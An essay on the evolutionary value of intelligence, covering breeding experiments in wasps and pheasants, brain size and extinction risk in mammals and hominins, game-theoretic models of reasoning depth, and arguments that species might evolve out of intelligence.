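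However, the large-brained wasps had hardly any more neuropil than the unselected ones. Their brains were larger relative to their bodies, partly because their bodies had become shorter, so the experiment was a weak test of what extra brain tissue can do. Both selected groups also remembered better than the unselected wasps, and the team could not explain why.

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, bred a parasitic wasp for fast learning instead. These wasps lived as long as unselected ones, laid as many eggs and had similar fat reserves. The only sign of a disadvantage was that learning fell back towards its original level once selection stopped. Van der Woude and colleagues cite another experiment in which selection improved wasps' visual learning without changing the relative size of any brain region the researchers examined. So in these insects,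 learning and brain size can change separately, and better learning doesn't always shorten life.

The laboratory results probably exaggerate the long-run disadvantages. Strong selection over a few dozen generations favours whatever useful genes are available, including some with harmful side effects that natural selection might remove over a longer period. Laboratories also lack most of the dangers and surprises that a better learner might handle well.

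### The slow pheasants

British gamekeepers routinely raise pheasants in captivity and then release them, so researchers could test the birds' learning indoors and their survival outdoors. In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) taught chicks to find mealworms in covered wells. In the first year, the position of a well showed whether it held food, and in the second year the colour of its border did. Once the chicks had practised, the team reversed the rule and measured how quickly each chick adjusted.

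The analysis covered 154 birds, of which 78 died within 60 days of release. The survivors had been about 30% slower to learn the reversal. The birds lived on farmland with feeders full of grain, so one explanation is that a bird did best by sticking to one reliable feeder and avoiding unfamiliar places where it might meet a fox. The birds' movements provided little support for this explanation, since birds that learned the reversal quickly visited no more feeders than slow learners, and chicks that explored more were no more likely to die.

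Madden and colleagues call the effect somewhat weak, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two years when each was analysed separately. Most studies they review found that better learners did better. For example, male striped mice that escaped quickly from mazes were more likely to survive to the breeding season, and female Australian magpies with higher test scores reproduced more successfully. The pheasants are still a useful case because people had made their surroundings so predictable, and Burkart and colleagues would expect general learning to be least useful there.

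### Large-brained mammals at risk today

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 living mammal species. They recorded brain and body weight, length of pregnancy, age at weaning, litter size and population density. They took extinction risk from the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature ranks species from "least concern" to "critically endangered".

They used path analysis, which tests competing diagrams of how traits affect one another to find those that best fit the data. The analysis also has to allow for shared ancestry. Chimpanzees and gorillas both have large brains and breed slowly, but they inherited much of this from the same ancestors, so counting them as two independent cases would exaggerate the evidence.

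The best diagrams linked brain size to extinction risk only indirectly. At a given body size, mammals with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and species with these traits were at greater risk. In primates, however, larger brains went with greater risk even after the analysis accounted for slow breeding, and the team doesn't know why.

The slow-breeding pattern also appeared among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, as expected if slow breeders cannot replace the animals they lose. It did not appear among the 40 species that faced habitat loss without hunting, but only 11 of those were under serious threat, so the test could easily have missed it.

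In all of the diagrams, brain size affects the pace of breeding, not the reverse. But slow breeding and long lives might have evolved first and made large brains advantageous. Large-brained mammals would then be just as endangered, but brain size would be a marker of their vulnerability rather than a cause of it.

Biologist Eric Abelson reached a similar result the same year, in work he did as a doctoral student. Inquirer's *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct* reports that he measured more than 1,650 museum specimens from 160 species in the Americas, from rodents to buffalo. According to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, he compared the relative brain sizes of several hundred living species with their Red List status. Larger-brained species were more likely to be endangered, and small-bodied species with large brains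 seemed to fare worst.

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues object that Abelson left out traits such as length of pregnancy, so his result can't separate a direct effect of brain size from the effect of slow breeding. An early account of his research, Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive*, had suggested that larger-brained rodents coped best as their surroundings changed, the opposite of his finding about small mammals. That is a reason not to put much weight on this finding by itself.

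### Large-brained mammals in the past

Abelson later studied fossil carnivores and found that species with larger brains relative to their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period. University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes the data, which cover 224 species from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. For most carnivores, such as an animal the size of a weasel, a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction. It made little difference for the largest 10% of species.

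*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) covers a much shorter and deadlier period, from about 115,000 to 500 years ago. Many of the world's largest land animals disappeared in that time, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and giant marsupials. Researchers usually blame human hunting, climate change or both. Dembitzer and colleagues compared the braincases of 50 mammal species that died out with those of 291 that are still alive.

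Surviving species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of the same body size. Much of that gap came from differences between animal groups. Sloths, armadillos and their relatives have small brains for their size, as do many marsupials, and these groups lost nearly all their large species. In the data, the largest extinct sloth weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while its largest living relative, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. Allowing for differences between such groups reduced the gap to 53%, and allowing for the full family tree reduced it to 14%.

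The smaller figure is a better measure of whether brain size itself mattered, because the raw comparison mostly shows that small-brained groups did badly, and those groups differ from elephants and deer in many other ways. They also lived mainly in South America and Australia, where extinctions were especially severe and the animals had never met human hunters. Even so, a gap of 14% is unlikely to be due to chance. Body weight was the best predictor of which species died out, and adding brain size improved the predictions.

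Among elephants and their relatives, the American mastodon had a relatively small brain and died out, while the larger-brained African and Asian elephants survived. But mastodons lived in North America, where people were recent arrivals, whereas African elephants had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for millions of years. This could explain the difference equally well.

### Birds

Research on birds mostly suggests that large brains help survival. The ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues found that larger-brained birds survive better in the wild. They also found that larger-brained birds and mammals are more likely to establish a lasting population when people bring them to a new region. According to Kotrschal and colleagues, other researchers found the same for reptiles but not for fish, and found that larger-brained birds are better at colonising cities.

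Species introductions come close to a natural experiment, because the animals suddenly face problems their ancestors never met. But people choose which species to introduce, and establishing a population in a new country is not the same as lasting a million years.

Larger brains do not seem to raise extinction risk in birds as they do in mammals. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that this is because birds often have more help raising their young. A mammal mother supplies most of the energy for her offspring's growing brain through pregnancy and milk. In birds with helpless chicks, the father or other adults often share the feeding, so a larger brain need not mean fewer young.

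Humans avoid this problem in a similar way, because fathers, grandmothers and older children help to feed a child. Women in hunter-gatherer societies typically give birth every three to four years, compared with every five or six for chimpanzees, even though human brains are more than three times as large. The slow breeding that endangers other large-brained mammals is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism about humans.

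### Droughts and hunters

Abelson reconciles his two results by saying that humans have changed what drives species extinct. A large brain may help an animal find water in a drought, but it cannot keep the animal alive in a poisoned river. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues add that hunting makes slow breeding a greater disadvantage. A simple example shows how large brains could help in one case and harm in the other. Its numbers are invented and give annual births minus deaths per 100 animals.

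| Conditions | Small-brained, fast breeder | Large-brained, slow breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 60 − 40 = +20 | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| Drought that doubles natural deaths | 60 − 80 = −20 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Hunters who kill another 15 | 60 − 55 = +5 | 20 − 25 = −5 |

The large-brained species survives the drought because few of its members die. Under hunting, its population shrinks because it has too few births to make up for the extra deaths. The result might change if the animals could learn to avoid the hunters, so the outcome depends largely on whether behaviour can reduce the danger.

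This explanation fits the ancient carnivores, today's hunted mammals and the birds whose brains don't slow their breeding. It fits the ice-age extinctions less well. Humans probably contributed to many of those extinctions, which should have made large brains a handicap, but Dembitzer and colleagues found that larger-brained species were more likely to survive.

Hunting with spears may have been slow enough for animals to learn to avoid people. Large-brained species might have adjusted over generations to a few hunters on foot, even though they could not adjust to guns, roads and the clearing of whole forests. Dembitzer and colleagues also suggest that larger-brained animals responded better to human hunters, but their data do not test this directly.

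The earlier extinctions may also have distorted the comparison between living species. Suppose there were once 100 species for each combination of large or small brains and fast or slow breeding, and the ice age wiped out 90% of the small-brained slow breeders but only 10% of each other group. The survivors would be 90 fast and 90 slow breeders with large brains, and 90 fast and 10 slow breeders with small brains. A new danger that harms only slow breeders would then threaten half of the large-brained species but only a tenth of the small-brained ones, even if brain size had no effect on breeding.

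This can't be the full explanation, because larger-brained guppies also had fewer offspring in experiments. But it means both mammal studies could be right. Large brains may have helped species survive the last wave of extinctions, and those same species may be more vulnerable to the present one.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Red List rankings estimate extinction risk, and none of the 474 species that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared had already died out. Rodents and bats, which make up most mammal species, were underrepresented. The ice-age comparison relies on only 50 extinct species. Relative brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence. None of these animals approaches human intelligence, so a pattern found among them may not extend to humans.

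### The other humans

The most relevant record is that of hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Several hominin species with very different brain sizes lived at the same time. The table gives rounded figures for some of the better-known species. The dates come from known fossils, so a species may have appeared earlier or lasted longer.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Known fossils (years ago) |
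|---|---|---|
| *Paranthropus boisei* | about 500 | 2.3 million to 1.2 million |
| *Homo erectus* | 550 to 1,250 | 2 million to 110,000 |
| Neanderthals | 1,200 to 1,750 | 400,000 to 40,000 |
| *Homo naledi* | 465 to 610 | 335,000 to 236,000 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 420 | 100,000 to 60,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 1,350 | 300,000 to today |

Some human relatives with small brains survived for a long time. *Paranthropus boisei* lasted about a million years in East Africa, much of it alongside the larger-brained *Homo erectus*. *Homo erectus* lasted more than six times as long as our species has so far. *Homo naledi*, with a brain less than half the size of ours, lived in southern Africa while early *Homo sapiens* lived elsewhere on the continent. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall, was still living on the Indonesian island of Flores more than 200,000 years after our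 species appeared.

Large brains did not guarantee survival. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but disappeared about 40,000 years ago. The Denisovans, a related population in Asia, also died out. The Harbin skull from China, which ancient proteins and DNA link to the Denisovans, held a brain of about 1,420 cubic centimetres.

The largest brains evolved late, so the species that had them had less time before *Homo sapiens* spread across the world. Neanderthals might have lasted another million years if we had stayed in Africa. The shorter survival of large-brained species therefore doesn't show that small-brained ones were more durable, and the small-brained species are all extinct too. The species are few, and researchers still dispute their boundaries, so no one can calculate a reliable effect of brain size.

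Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had brains of about the same size, so comparing them is more informative. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and the genome of at least one shows close inbreeding. *Homo sapiens* may have had larger populations, wider social networks or better tools. Some Neanderthals also had children with *Homo sapiens*, and most people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. Researchers disagree about how much each of these factors mattered, but brain size alone can't explain why only one of the two species survived.

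## Do smarter strategies drive out simpler ones?

Breeding experiments show that cleverness is sometimes an advantage and sometimes not, but they don't explain the difference well. A small model helps explain it. Suppose a population contains naive individuals, who follow a fixed habit, and sophisticated ones, who work out what their partner is about to do. A sophisticate loses *c* in every encounter by doing this. A sophisticate who meets a naive partner gains *b*, and the partner loses nothing. For example, a bird might find a good feeding place by watching where a less observant bird digs. Two sophisticates gain nothing from each other.

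If *q* is the share of sophisticates, each of them meets a naive partner with probability 1 − *q*. Their advantage over naive individuals is therefore

*b*(1 − *q*) − *c*

Sophisticates spread while their advantage is positive, but the advantage shrinks as they spread because they meet fewer naive partners. The population settles where the advantage is zero, at *q* = 1 − *c*/*b*. If *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, 80% of the population is sophisticated. Sophisticates then earn as much as naive individuals, so the population is no better off than when everyone was naive.

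Now suppose the sophisticate takes the 10 from the naive partner. Naive individuals lose *b* whenever they meet a sophisticate, or *bq* on average, so the advantage of sophistication becomes *b*(1 − *q*) − *c* + *bq*, which equals *b* − *c* at every *q*. Sophistication takes over completely. Everyone then loses 2 and gains nothing, because there is nobody left to exploit. An individual who went back to the old habit would still do worse, saving 2 but losing 10.

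If *c* rose from 2 to 8, the share of sophisticates in the first population would fall from 80% to 20%. But in the second population, it would stay at 100% until *c* passed 10, then drop to zero.

### Reasoning about other people's reasoning

Sophistication comes in degrees, which economists often describe with the level-*k* model, where *k* is the number of steps a player reasons ahead. The Travelers' Dilemma, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, shows how the model works. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 200 without consulting each other. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives the lower number minus 2.

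- A level-0 player names a number at random.
- A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0, and can do no better than 196. A higher number pays only if the partner's is higher still, and near 200 there are few such numbers left.
- A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1, expects 196, and names 195 to collect 197.
- A level-3 player expects 195 and names 194.

Each further level names a number one lower, until level 195 reaches 2. If both players name 2, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. But experimenters rarely observe levels above 3, according to *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* (2015). This is puzzling, because if deeper reasoners outwit shallower ones, we would expect people to have evolved to reason more deeply.

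### Being right without being smart

The economist Dale Stahl was among the first to model this. In his *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991), a population plays one game repeatedly. Each "dumb" player always makes the same move. The lowest level of smart players know how common each kind of dumb player is and respond to that. The next level also know what the lowest level will do, and so on. Types that earn more become more common.

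In Stahl's model, dumb players never die out as long as smartness has some limit, even when thinking doesn't reduce a player's payoff. When careful reasoning rules out all but one move, players born with any other move disappear. But those born with the right move earn exactly as much as the players who work it out, so "being right is just as good as being smart", as Stahl puts it. If each extra level of smartness reduces a player's payoff further, without limit, the smartest players die out.

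Stahl anticipated the objection that a single game seems an unfair test of intelligence. With several games, a dumb player could inherit a separate habit for each, as simple animals respond differently to different objects, and those lucky enough to inherit the right habits would again do as well as the smart players. He suspected that even with an endless variety of games, sorting them into a few kinds might be good enough.

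This reply works only if the right habits can evolve. With three possible moves in each game, there are 59,049 possible sets of habits for 10 games and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 games, far more than any population could contain. The population doesn't need to contain every set, because selection can build a good set one habit at a time, as it presumably did for the digging wasp. But that takes many generations, so the same games have to keep coming back.

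### When deeper reasoning doesn't pay

Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, found that in the level-*k* model itself, shallower types survive alongside deeper ones under plausible conditions, which mostly concern the games people play. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, examined these conditions for a closely related model in which each type expects its opponents to be a mixture of all the lower types.

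When two people want to meet and one meeting place is nicer than the other, everyone who reasons at level 1 or above picks the nicer one. Random players die out, but reasoning beyond level 1 gains nothing. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals each decide whether to fight over food or give way, and the best move is the opposite of the partner's. No single level can take over in this game, because if everyone reasoned at the same level, they would all behave alike, and a player at a different level who did the opposite would do better.

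Deep reasoners drive out shallow ones in what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, such as the Travelers' Dilemma, where the best reply to any move is a slightly more cunning one. But the result can reverse if players know something about each other. Suppose deeper reasoners can recognise shallower ones, and two players of the same level recognise each other and go straight to the Nash equilibrium. Two level-2 players then name 2 and earn 2 each. When a level-1 player meets a level-2 player, the level-1 player names 196 and earns 193, while the level-2 player names 195 and earns 197. A lone level-1 player among level-2 players therefore earns nearly a hundred times as much as they do. If these were the only two levels, the population would settle at about half of each.

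Mohlin got similar results with two other assumptions about how equals behave, which helps because it is a little strange that players clever enough to recognise an equal would do so badly together. In another of his games, random players make up 79% of the population in the long run, because all the reasoners choose a move that earns nothing when both players choose it.

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, found a similar advantage in being slow to learn. Their players occasionally reconsider their moves, and evolution changes how strongly they respond to payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying a partner always earns a higher payoff than cooperating, responses often grew stronger without limit. This often didn't happen in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would prefer the other to shovel but would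 rather shovel than stay stuck.

In one example, the erratic driver has a 45% chance of stopping each time he reconsiders while he is shovelling, but only a 27% chance of starting while the other driver shovels. When he stops, the sharper driver sees that shovelling is now the better choice and starts. The erratic driver therefore gets the better deal more often, without planning it. In the models of Mohlin and of Couto and colleagues, thinking doesn't reduce a player's payoff. If it did, the cleverer types would do worse.

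### Why new games matter

Vervet monkeys have a cry that warns of leopards. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives this cry, and all the monkeys scatter. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2013), in *The Evolution of ‘Theory of Mind’*, describe two ways a monkey could have come to do this. It might understand that other monkeys fear leopards and exploit their fear. Or it might once have given the cry by accident while losing, benefited, and done it ever since. In similar fights, both kinds of monkey do equally well. Only the first kind could use the same knowledge in a new situation, such as getting a rival away from a fruit tree.

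Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, built a model around this difference and reached the opposite conclusion from Stahl. If new games keep appearing, agents who learn what others want beat agents who learn each game separately, even if learning what others want requires slightly more resources.

Robalino and Robson (2014) describe the simplest case in a working paper of the same title. The first player chooses left or right, and the second then chooses between two outcomes on that side. Players know what each outcome is worth to themselves but not to the other player. New outcomes appear from time to time. Naive players treat each new game as unrelated to earlier ones, whereas sophisticated players watch what second players choose and remember which outcomes those players prefer.

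Suppose the left side offers the first player 10 or 1, and the right side 6 or 4, depending on what the second player chooses. A naive player who compares the averages goes left, since 5.5 is more than 5. If second players are equally likely to prefer either outcome on each side, the naive player earns 5.5 on average. A player who knows the second player's preferences goes left only when that leads to 10, and earns 7.5 on average. This knowledge adds 2 to the average payoff, so it is worthwhile if acquiring it reduces the payoff by less than 2.

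This knowledge is also much quicker to acquire than experience of every game, because a few preferences determine what happens in a huge number of games.

| Outcomes | Pairs of outcomes to compare | Possible games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 trillion |

When the 101st outcome appears, a sophisticated player has 100 new comparisons to learn. A naive player faces about four million new games.

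So the rate of novelty decides who wins. With about 100 outcomes, if people play fewer than roughly 100 games before the next outcome appears, even sophisticated players can't keep up, and any extra cost of sophistication may put them behind. If people play more than roughly a million, naive players have seen most games before and may do just as well. Between these limits, sophisticated players take over. (Strictly, the proof covers what happens as the number of outcomes grows without limit, so the figures for 100 are only an illustration.)

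Stahl's lucky dumb players lose their advantage here because no inherited habit can be right for every future game. They keep making mistakes in a fixed share of new games, so sophisticated players win even if sophistication carries a small disadvantage. Sophistication might even require fewer resources overall, since storing 4,950 preferences takes less memory than storing the right move for millions of games.

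Robalino and Robson's naive players may be too naive, because they can't treat a new situation like a similar one they have met before, as real animals often do. A creature with rough rules for similar cases might do nearly as well as one that understands what others want, at least while the new games resemble old ones.

Kimbrough and colleagues tested whether people learn in this way. Their volunteers played 90 rounds of a two-stage game with changing, anonymous partners. First players knew only their own payoffs, but they could learn the second players' preferences, which were all the same. In the last 60 rounds, the researchers chose outcomes for which comparing averages always gave the wrong answer. First players still improved, and those who reported better social skills in questionnaires about autistic traits learned faster. According to Robalino and Robson, players learned their opponents'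 preferences but not complete games.

This shows that people have the ability and that it varies between them, which selection would need. It doesn't show that novelty produced the ability. The experiment used fixed sets of outcomes, and the results didn't affect how many children anyone had.

### How deep does reasoning go?

Understanding what others want is very different from reasoning many steps ahead. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players who learn about each other over many rounds. Level-0 players track only how often their partner makes each move. Level-1 players try to work out what a level-0 partner has learned, and so on up to level 4.

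In hide and seek, where one player wins whatever the other loses, level 0 died out first, then level 1, until only level 4 remained. In a coordination game, where both players want to do the same thing but each prefers a different option, level 0 disappeared, leaving a mix of levels 1 and 2. When the games were long enough, most mixtures of the two games produced the same result.

Coordination favours shallower reasoning because one player has to lead and the other has to follow. Two level-1 players fail because they reason identically, but two level-2 players usually succeed by misjudging each other. One decides her partner is level 0, and the other decides hers is level 1. Players above level 2 coordinate no better than level-2 players.

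Devaine and colleagues didn't penalize deeper reasoning in their simulations, so the simulations can explain, without appealing to the brain's energy use, why people reason only a few steps ahead. But level 4 won at hide and seek partly because the simulations included no level 5, so they don't show at what level competition alone would stop favoring deeper reasoning.

Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, found a limit in the Centipede Game, which mixes cooperation and competition. Two players alternate, and on each turn a player either takes a pot of money or passes. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass. Whoever takes it gets 80%, and the other player gets the rest. In the four-turn version, the second player has the last turn and should take 3.2, because passing would end the game and leave her with 1.6. Foreseeing this, the first player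 should take on the turn before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player should take 0.4 on the first turn. If both players always passed, the first would receive 6.4 and the second 1.6. In experiments, most people pass for a while.

The simulated players started with a belief about when others would take the pot and reasoned up to four steps from it, with some chance of a mistake at each step. Two steps became the most common depth and four the least common, although the simulation imposed no penalty for extra steps. Most players also evolved to be too optimistic about how long others would keep passing.

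One reason for the limit is that each extra step of reasoning adds another chance of error. At the error rate that best matched human behaviour, 19% per step, a player completes two steps without a mistake 66% of the time and four steps only 43% of the time. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports that these errors caused players who reasoned four or five steps to disappear under strong selection. In one case, the population settled at about 60% optimists who reasoned one step and 40% who did not reason at all.

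Deep reasoners may also see tricks where there are none. In simulations from *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), agents who thought three steps ahead became suspicious even of partners who behaved randomly.

The preference for two steps of reasoning isn't very robust. When Lenaerts and colleagues kept the pot the same size throughout, players who didn't reason at all became the most common. Two other models of the reasoning process favoured zero or one step. The researchers focused on the version that best fitted how people play, so its resemblance to human behaviour is only weak evidence that human reasoning evolved this way.

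### Clever rivals

Novelty can come from a competitor as well as from the weather or a new habitat. Mohlin retells an experiment from the 1970s with two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock. Belle had seen where the experimenters hid some food, but Rock was dominant and took it whenever she uncovered it. She began to sit on the food, and he learned to push her aside and search there. She then sat further away and waited until he looked elsewhere, so he wandered off and suddenly turned round. When the experimenters hid an extra piece of food some distance from the pile, Belle led Rock to it and ran for the pile while he was busy. Eventually he ignored the single piece and kept watching her, and she threw tantrums.

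The field and the food hardly changed, but each animal kept facing new problems because the other kept finding new answers. Intelligent rivals can therefore create the novelty that makes intelligence useful. This goes beyond what Robalino and Robson proved, because new outcomes in their model appear regardless of how clever the players are.

Rivalry doesn't always keep producing novelty, either. In the Travelers' Dilemma, the competition to outthink other players ends when everyone names 2, and a player born with the habit of naming 2 does as well as one who reasoned through 195 levels. For novelty to continue, rivals have to keep inventing new moves, as Belle and Rock did, rather than think further ahead in the same game.

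Hide and seek has no final answer of this kind, but a player who chooses by tossing a coin breaks even on average against any opponent, however clever. Deep reasoners who play only each other also break even on average, so if thinking used any resources at all, a coin-tosser would do better than the deep reasoners in a population full of them. This also undermines the opening example in which sophistication always takes over, because that example assumed that naive individuals can't protect themselves. A hare that zigzags at random may escape a fox that is much better at predicting. Belle couldn't escape this way because the food was in one place and she had to go there.

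This evidence suggests that selection favours intelligence as long as the environment, including any clever rivals, keeps producing problems that inherited behaviour doesn't solve. The problems also have to arrive slowly enough for individuals to learn from them.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models are about outguessing other players, but much of human intelligence deals with problems that don't involve an opponent. A better spear or a way to store grain needn't become less useful as other people get cleverer, so selection may favour intelligence more than these models predict.

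Naive players in these models also can't borrow an idea from a clever neighbour. In a human group, one person can invent a fish trap and everyone else can copy it. Copying makes each invention far more valuable to the group, but it also lets individuals benefit without being able to invent anything themselves. It is hard to say which effect is larger without a model that includes both.

The models mostly track each type's share of the population, not whether the population survives. In the second opening example, everyone becomes sophisticated and loses 2 without gaining anything. If births had exceeded deaths by less than 2 before this, the population would shrink until it died out, while its share of sophisticates stayed at 100%.

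## Could an intelligent species evolve out of its intelligence?

If selection favours intelligence only while new problems keep appearing, a species that solved most of its problems might slowly lose the ability to solve new ones. The novelist Karl Schroeder used this idea in *Permanence* (2002), in which astrobiologists discover that no species they have studied stayed self-aware for its whole history. The descendants of earlier starfaring species lived on, but without tools, culture or records.

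Ćirković's *Permanence* (2005), an essay named after Schroeder's novel, examines whether intelligent species losing their intelligence could explain the Fermi paradox. He calls this explanation adaptationist, after the view in biology that natural selection explains most traits of living things. On this account, intelligence is no more special than the colour of a butterfly's wings, and it disappears once it stops being an advantage. Schroeder's characters mostly talk about consciousness, which a species might lose while still being able to solve problems. It would lose general intelligence only if it could no longer solve them.

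One of the novel's two separate arguments compares people with crocodiles. People could live in a swamp by using machines or draining it. But over thousands or millions of years there would be uprisings, wars and system failures, and after any of these the crocodiles would take over again, since "all they have to do to survive is swim and eat". Technology needs upkeep, so any long breakdown favours creatures whose bodies already suit the place.

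The other argument, which doesn't require a breakdown, is that conscious thought evolved to deal with unforeseen situations, and whatever a species masters becomes instinctive. Our ancestors presumably had to think hard about throwing a spear, which we can do without thinking. A species that had fully mastered physics would use quantum mechanics just as instinctively, and might eventually run its machines without thinking at all. On this view, success causes the loss of intelligence, so a species that progresses faster also declines sooner.

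The palaeontologist David Raup had suggested something similar at a conference in 1987. He speculated that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio, just as animals here evolved calls. These animals could keep signalling for much longer than a civilisation could, because cultures change quickly. Some fish signal to each other with weak electric fields, so the idea isn't absurd, though no known animal uses radio.

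### What a breakdown would favour

The crocodile argument explains the loss of technology better than the loss of intelligence. For most of the past 300,000 years, humans had no machines to maintain, and they relied on intelligence to track animals, make fire and find water. The survivors of a collapse would need it again. On a planet without breathable air, everyone would die if the technology failed. For intelligence to fade, people would have to live for many generations in a place where they could survive without technology and where a tougher body or faster breeding helped more than cleverness.

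Schroeder's example also understates how much intelligent species change their surroundings. Humans have endangered several species of crocodile by hunting them and destroying wetlands. A rival better adapted to a swamp cannot benefit from a breakdown if it is already extinct.

Ćirković himself objects that a civilisation could build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each starting to work when the previous ones fail. Every ring will fail eventually, but the civilisation can keep adding more. Suppose there are five rings, each with a 1% chance of being out of action in any given century. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five are out in the same century is 1 in 10 billion. The chance of that happening at least once in a billion years is about 1 in 1,000.

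The weak point is the assumption that the rings fail independently. A war might destroy several at once, and a slow change in the people who maintain them could weaken all of them together. In the novel, the builders of one ancient civilisation know what happened to their predecessors and try to avoid it, but fitter descendants still replace them on every world. Safety mechanisms protect against accidents, but they protect against gradual selection only if someone also monitors and corrects what is being selected.

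*Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) adds that culture need not follow the rules of biological evolution. People can change a harmful custom within a lifetime, whereas genes take many generations to spread, so a society that noticed it was becoming less intelligent would have time to react. Intelligence might also pass to machines, which need not evolve as animals do.

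They also question whether intelligence is an ordinary adaptation. Thick fur is useful in the cold but a burden in the heat, so it tends to disappear when the climate warms. The ability to make a coat and take it off is useful in both. Intelligence in this sense is adaptability, and a changing environment should favour it. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence must disappear because environments change, but it doesn't apply if the environment stops changing.

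### Can physics become an instinct?

Schroeder's second argument combines two different processes, skills becoming automatic through practice and skills becoming inborn through selection. After enough practice, a cyclist stops thinking about her balance, but her children still have to learn to ride. For a skill to become inborn, selection has to favour the same behaviour for a very long time. Throwing may meet this condition, because humans and their ancestors have probably thrown things for hundreds of thousands of years. Quantum mechanics is about a century old, and engineers keep finding new uses for it, so people would stop using any one kind of machine before selection could produce an instinct for running it.

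So the argument requires technology to stop changing. The astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov suggested that this could happen if the universe contains only a finite amount to discover, and that intelligence would then end when no questions remained. Ćirković and colleagues answer that knowledge may have no limit. They cite Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent, precisely stated system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so mathematicians can never finish their work.

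But selection preserves intelligence only if intelligence helps people leave descendants. There could be infinitely many theorems left to prove after people had solved the last practical problem. Ćirković and colleagues foresee this objection and reply that usefulness depends on the culture. That is true, but even in a culture that admires mathematicians, selection would preserve mathematical ability only if mathematicians had more surviving children.

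Automation is a more plausible way to reach the same result. If machines did all the thinking that survival required, people wouldn't need instincts for physics. Selection would stop removing mutations that harm intelligence, and any energy saved by a smaller brain would become an advantage. Mexican cavefish lost their eyes after their ancestors moved into dark caves, while related fish at the surface kept theirs. If the machines could solve new problems themselves, general intelligence would still exist, though humans would no longer have it.

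### Every world would have to revert

The loss of intelligence could explain why we see no other civilisations in the galaxy only if it were almost universal. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even a 99% rate of self-destruction would hardly weaken the paradox, and the same applies to losing intelligence. If a civilisation settled 10,000 worlds and the populations of 99% of them lost their intelligence, the remaining 100 could resettle the other worlds.

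Schroeder's idea does better here than explanations based on nuclear war, because natural selection operates on every inhabited world, while wars would have to break out separately on each. Still, in the novel, starfarers could always return and easily take over from their unthinking descendants. That suggests a repeating cycle, which would be visible some of the time.

Ćirković and colleagues also consider what a civilisation would leave behind if its species lost its intelligence. It might remain at its technological peak for millions of years, long enough to surround its star with solar collectors, a structure that astronomers call a Dyson shell. The shell would probably last much longer than its builders, but Ćirković and colleagues cite early searches that found none near the Sun. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis as an explanation of cosmic silence, but a species that never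 left its home planet could lose its intelligence without leaving anything we could see.

### Brains that shrank

Animals have evolved smaller brains many times. *Myotragus*, a small relative of goats, lived on the Balearic Islands for about five million years without large predators. Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà estimated in 2004 that its brain was about half the size of a similar-sized relative's. Its eyes were also small. It was well suited to its island, but it died out around the time people arrived.

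Eleanor Weston and Adrian Lister reported in 2009 that extinct dwarf hippos on Madagascar had brains up to 30% smaller than expected for a mainland hippo shrunk to the same size. They offered this as a model for *Homo floresiensis*, the small-brained human relative from Flores. If it descended from *Homo erectus* with a brain of about 900 cubic centimetres, its brain shrank by more than half.

If *Homo floresiensis* descended from a larger-brained ancestor, it would be the closest known case of a human lineage evolving out of its intelligence. But it may have descended from an earlier human relative whose brain was already small. Researchers also found stone tools with its remains, so even if its brain did shrink, it had not gone back to living by instinct.

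Domestic animals also have smaller brains than their wild relatives. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) lists cows, horses, llamas, pigs, rats and guinea pigs. *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established* (Cucchi, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compared the skulls of 185 modern and 22 prehistoric wolves and dogs. By 5,000 years ago, dogs in western Europe had brains 46% smaller than those of wolves, about the size of a modern small terrier's. Smaller bodies probably account for part of this. Supposed early dogs from the ice age showed no reduction.

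Domestication is a fair comparison for a species that technology feeds and protects, but it doesn't show a simple loss of intelligence. Dogs are unusually good at following human gestures, and domesticated animals' smaller brains might mainly reflect reduced fear or weaker senses.

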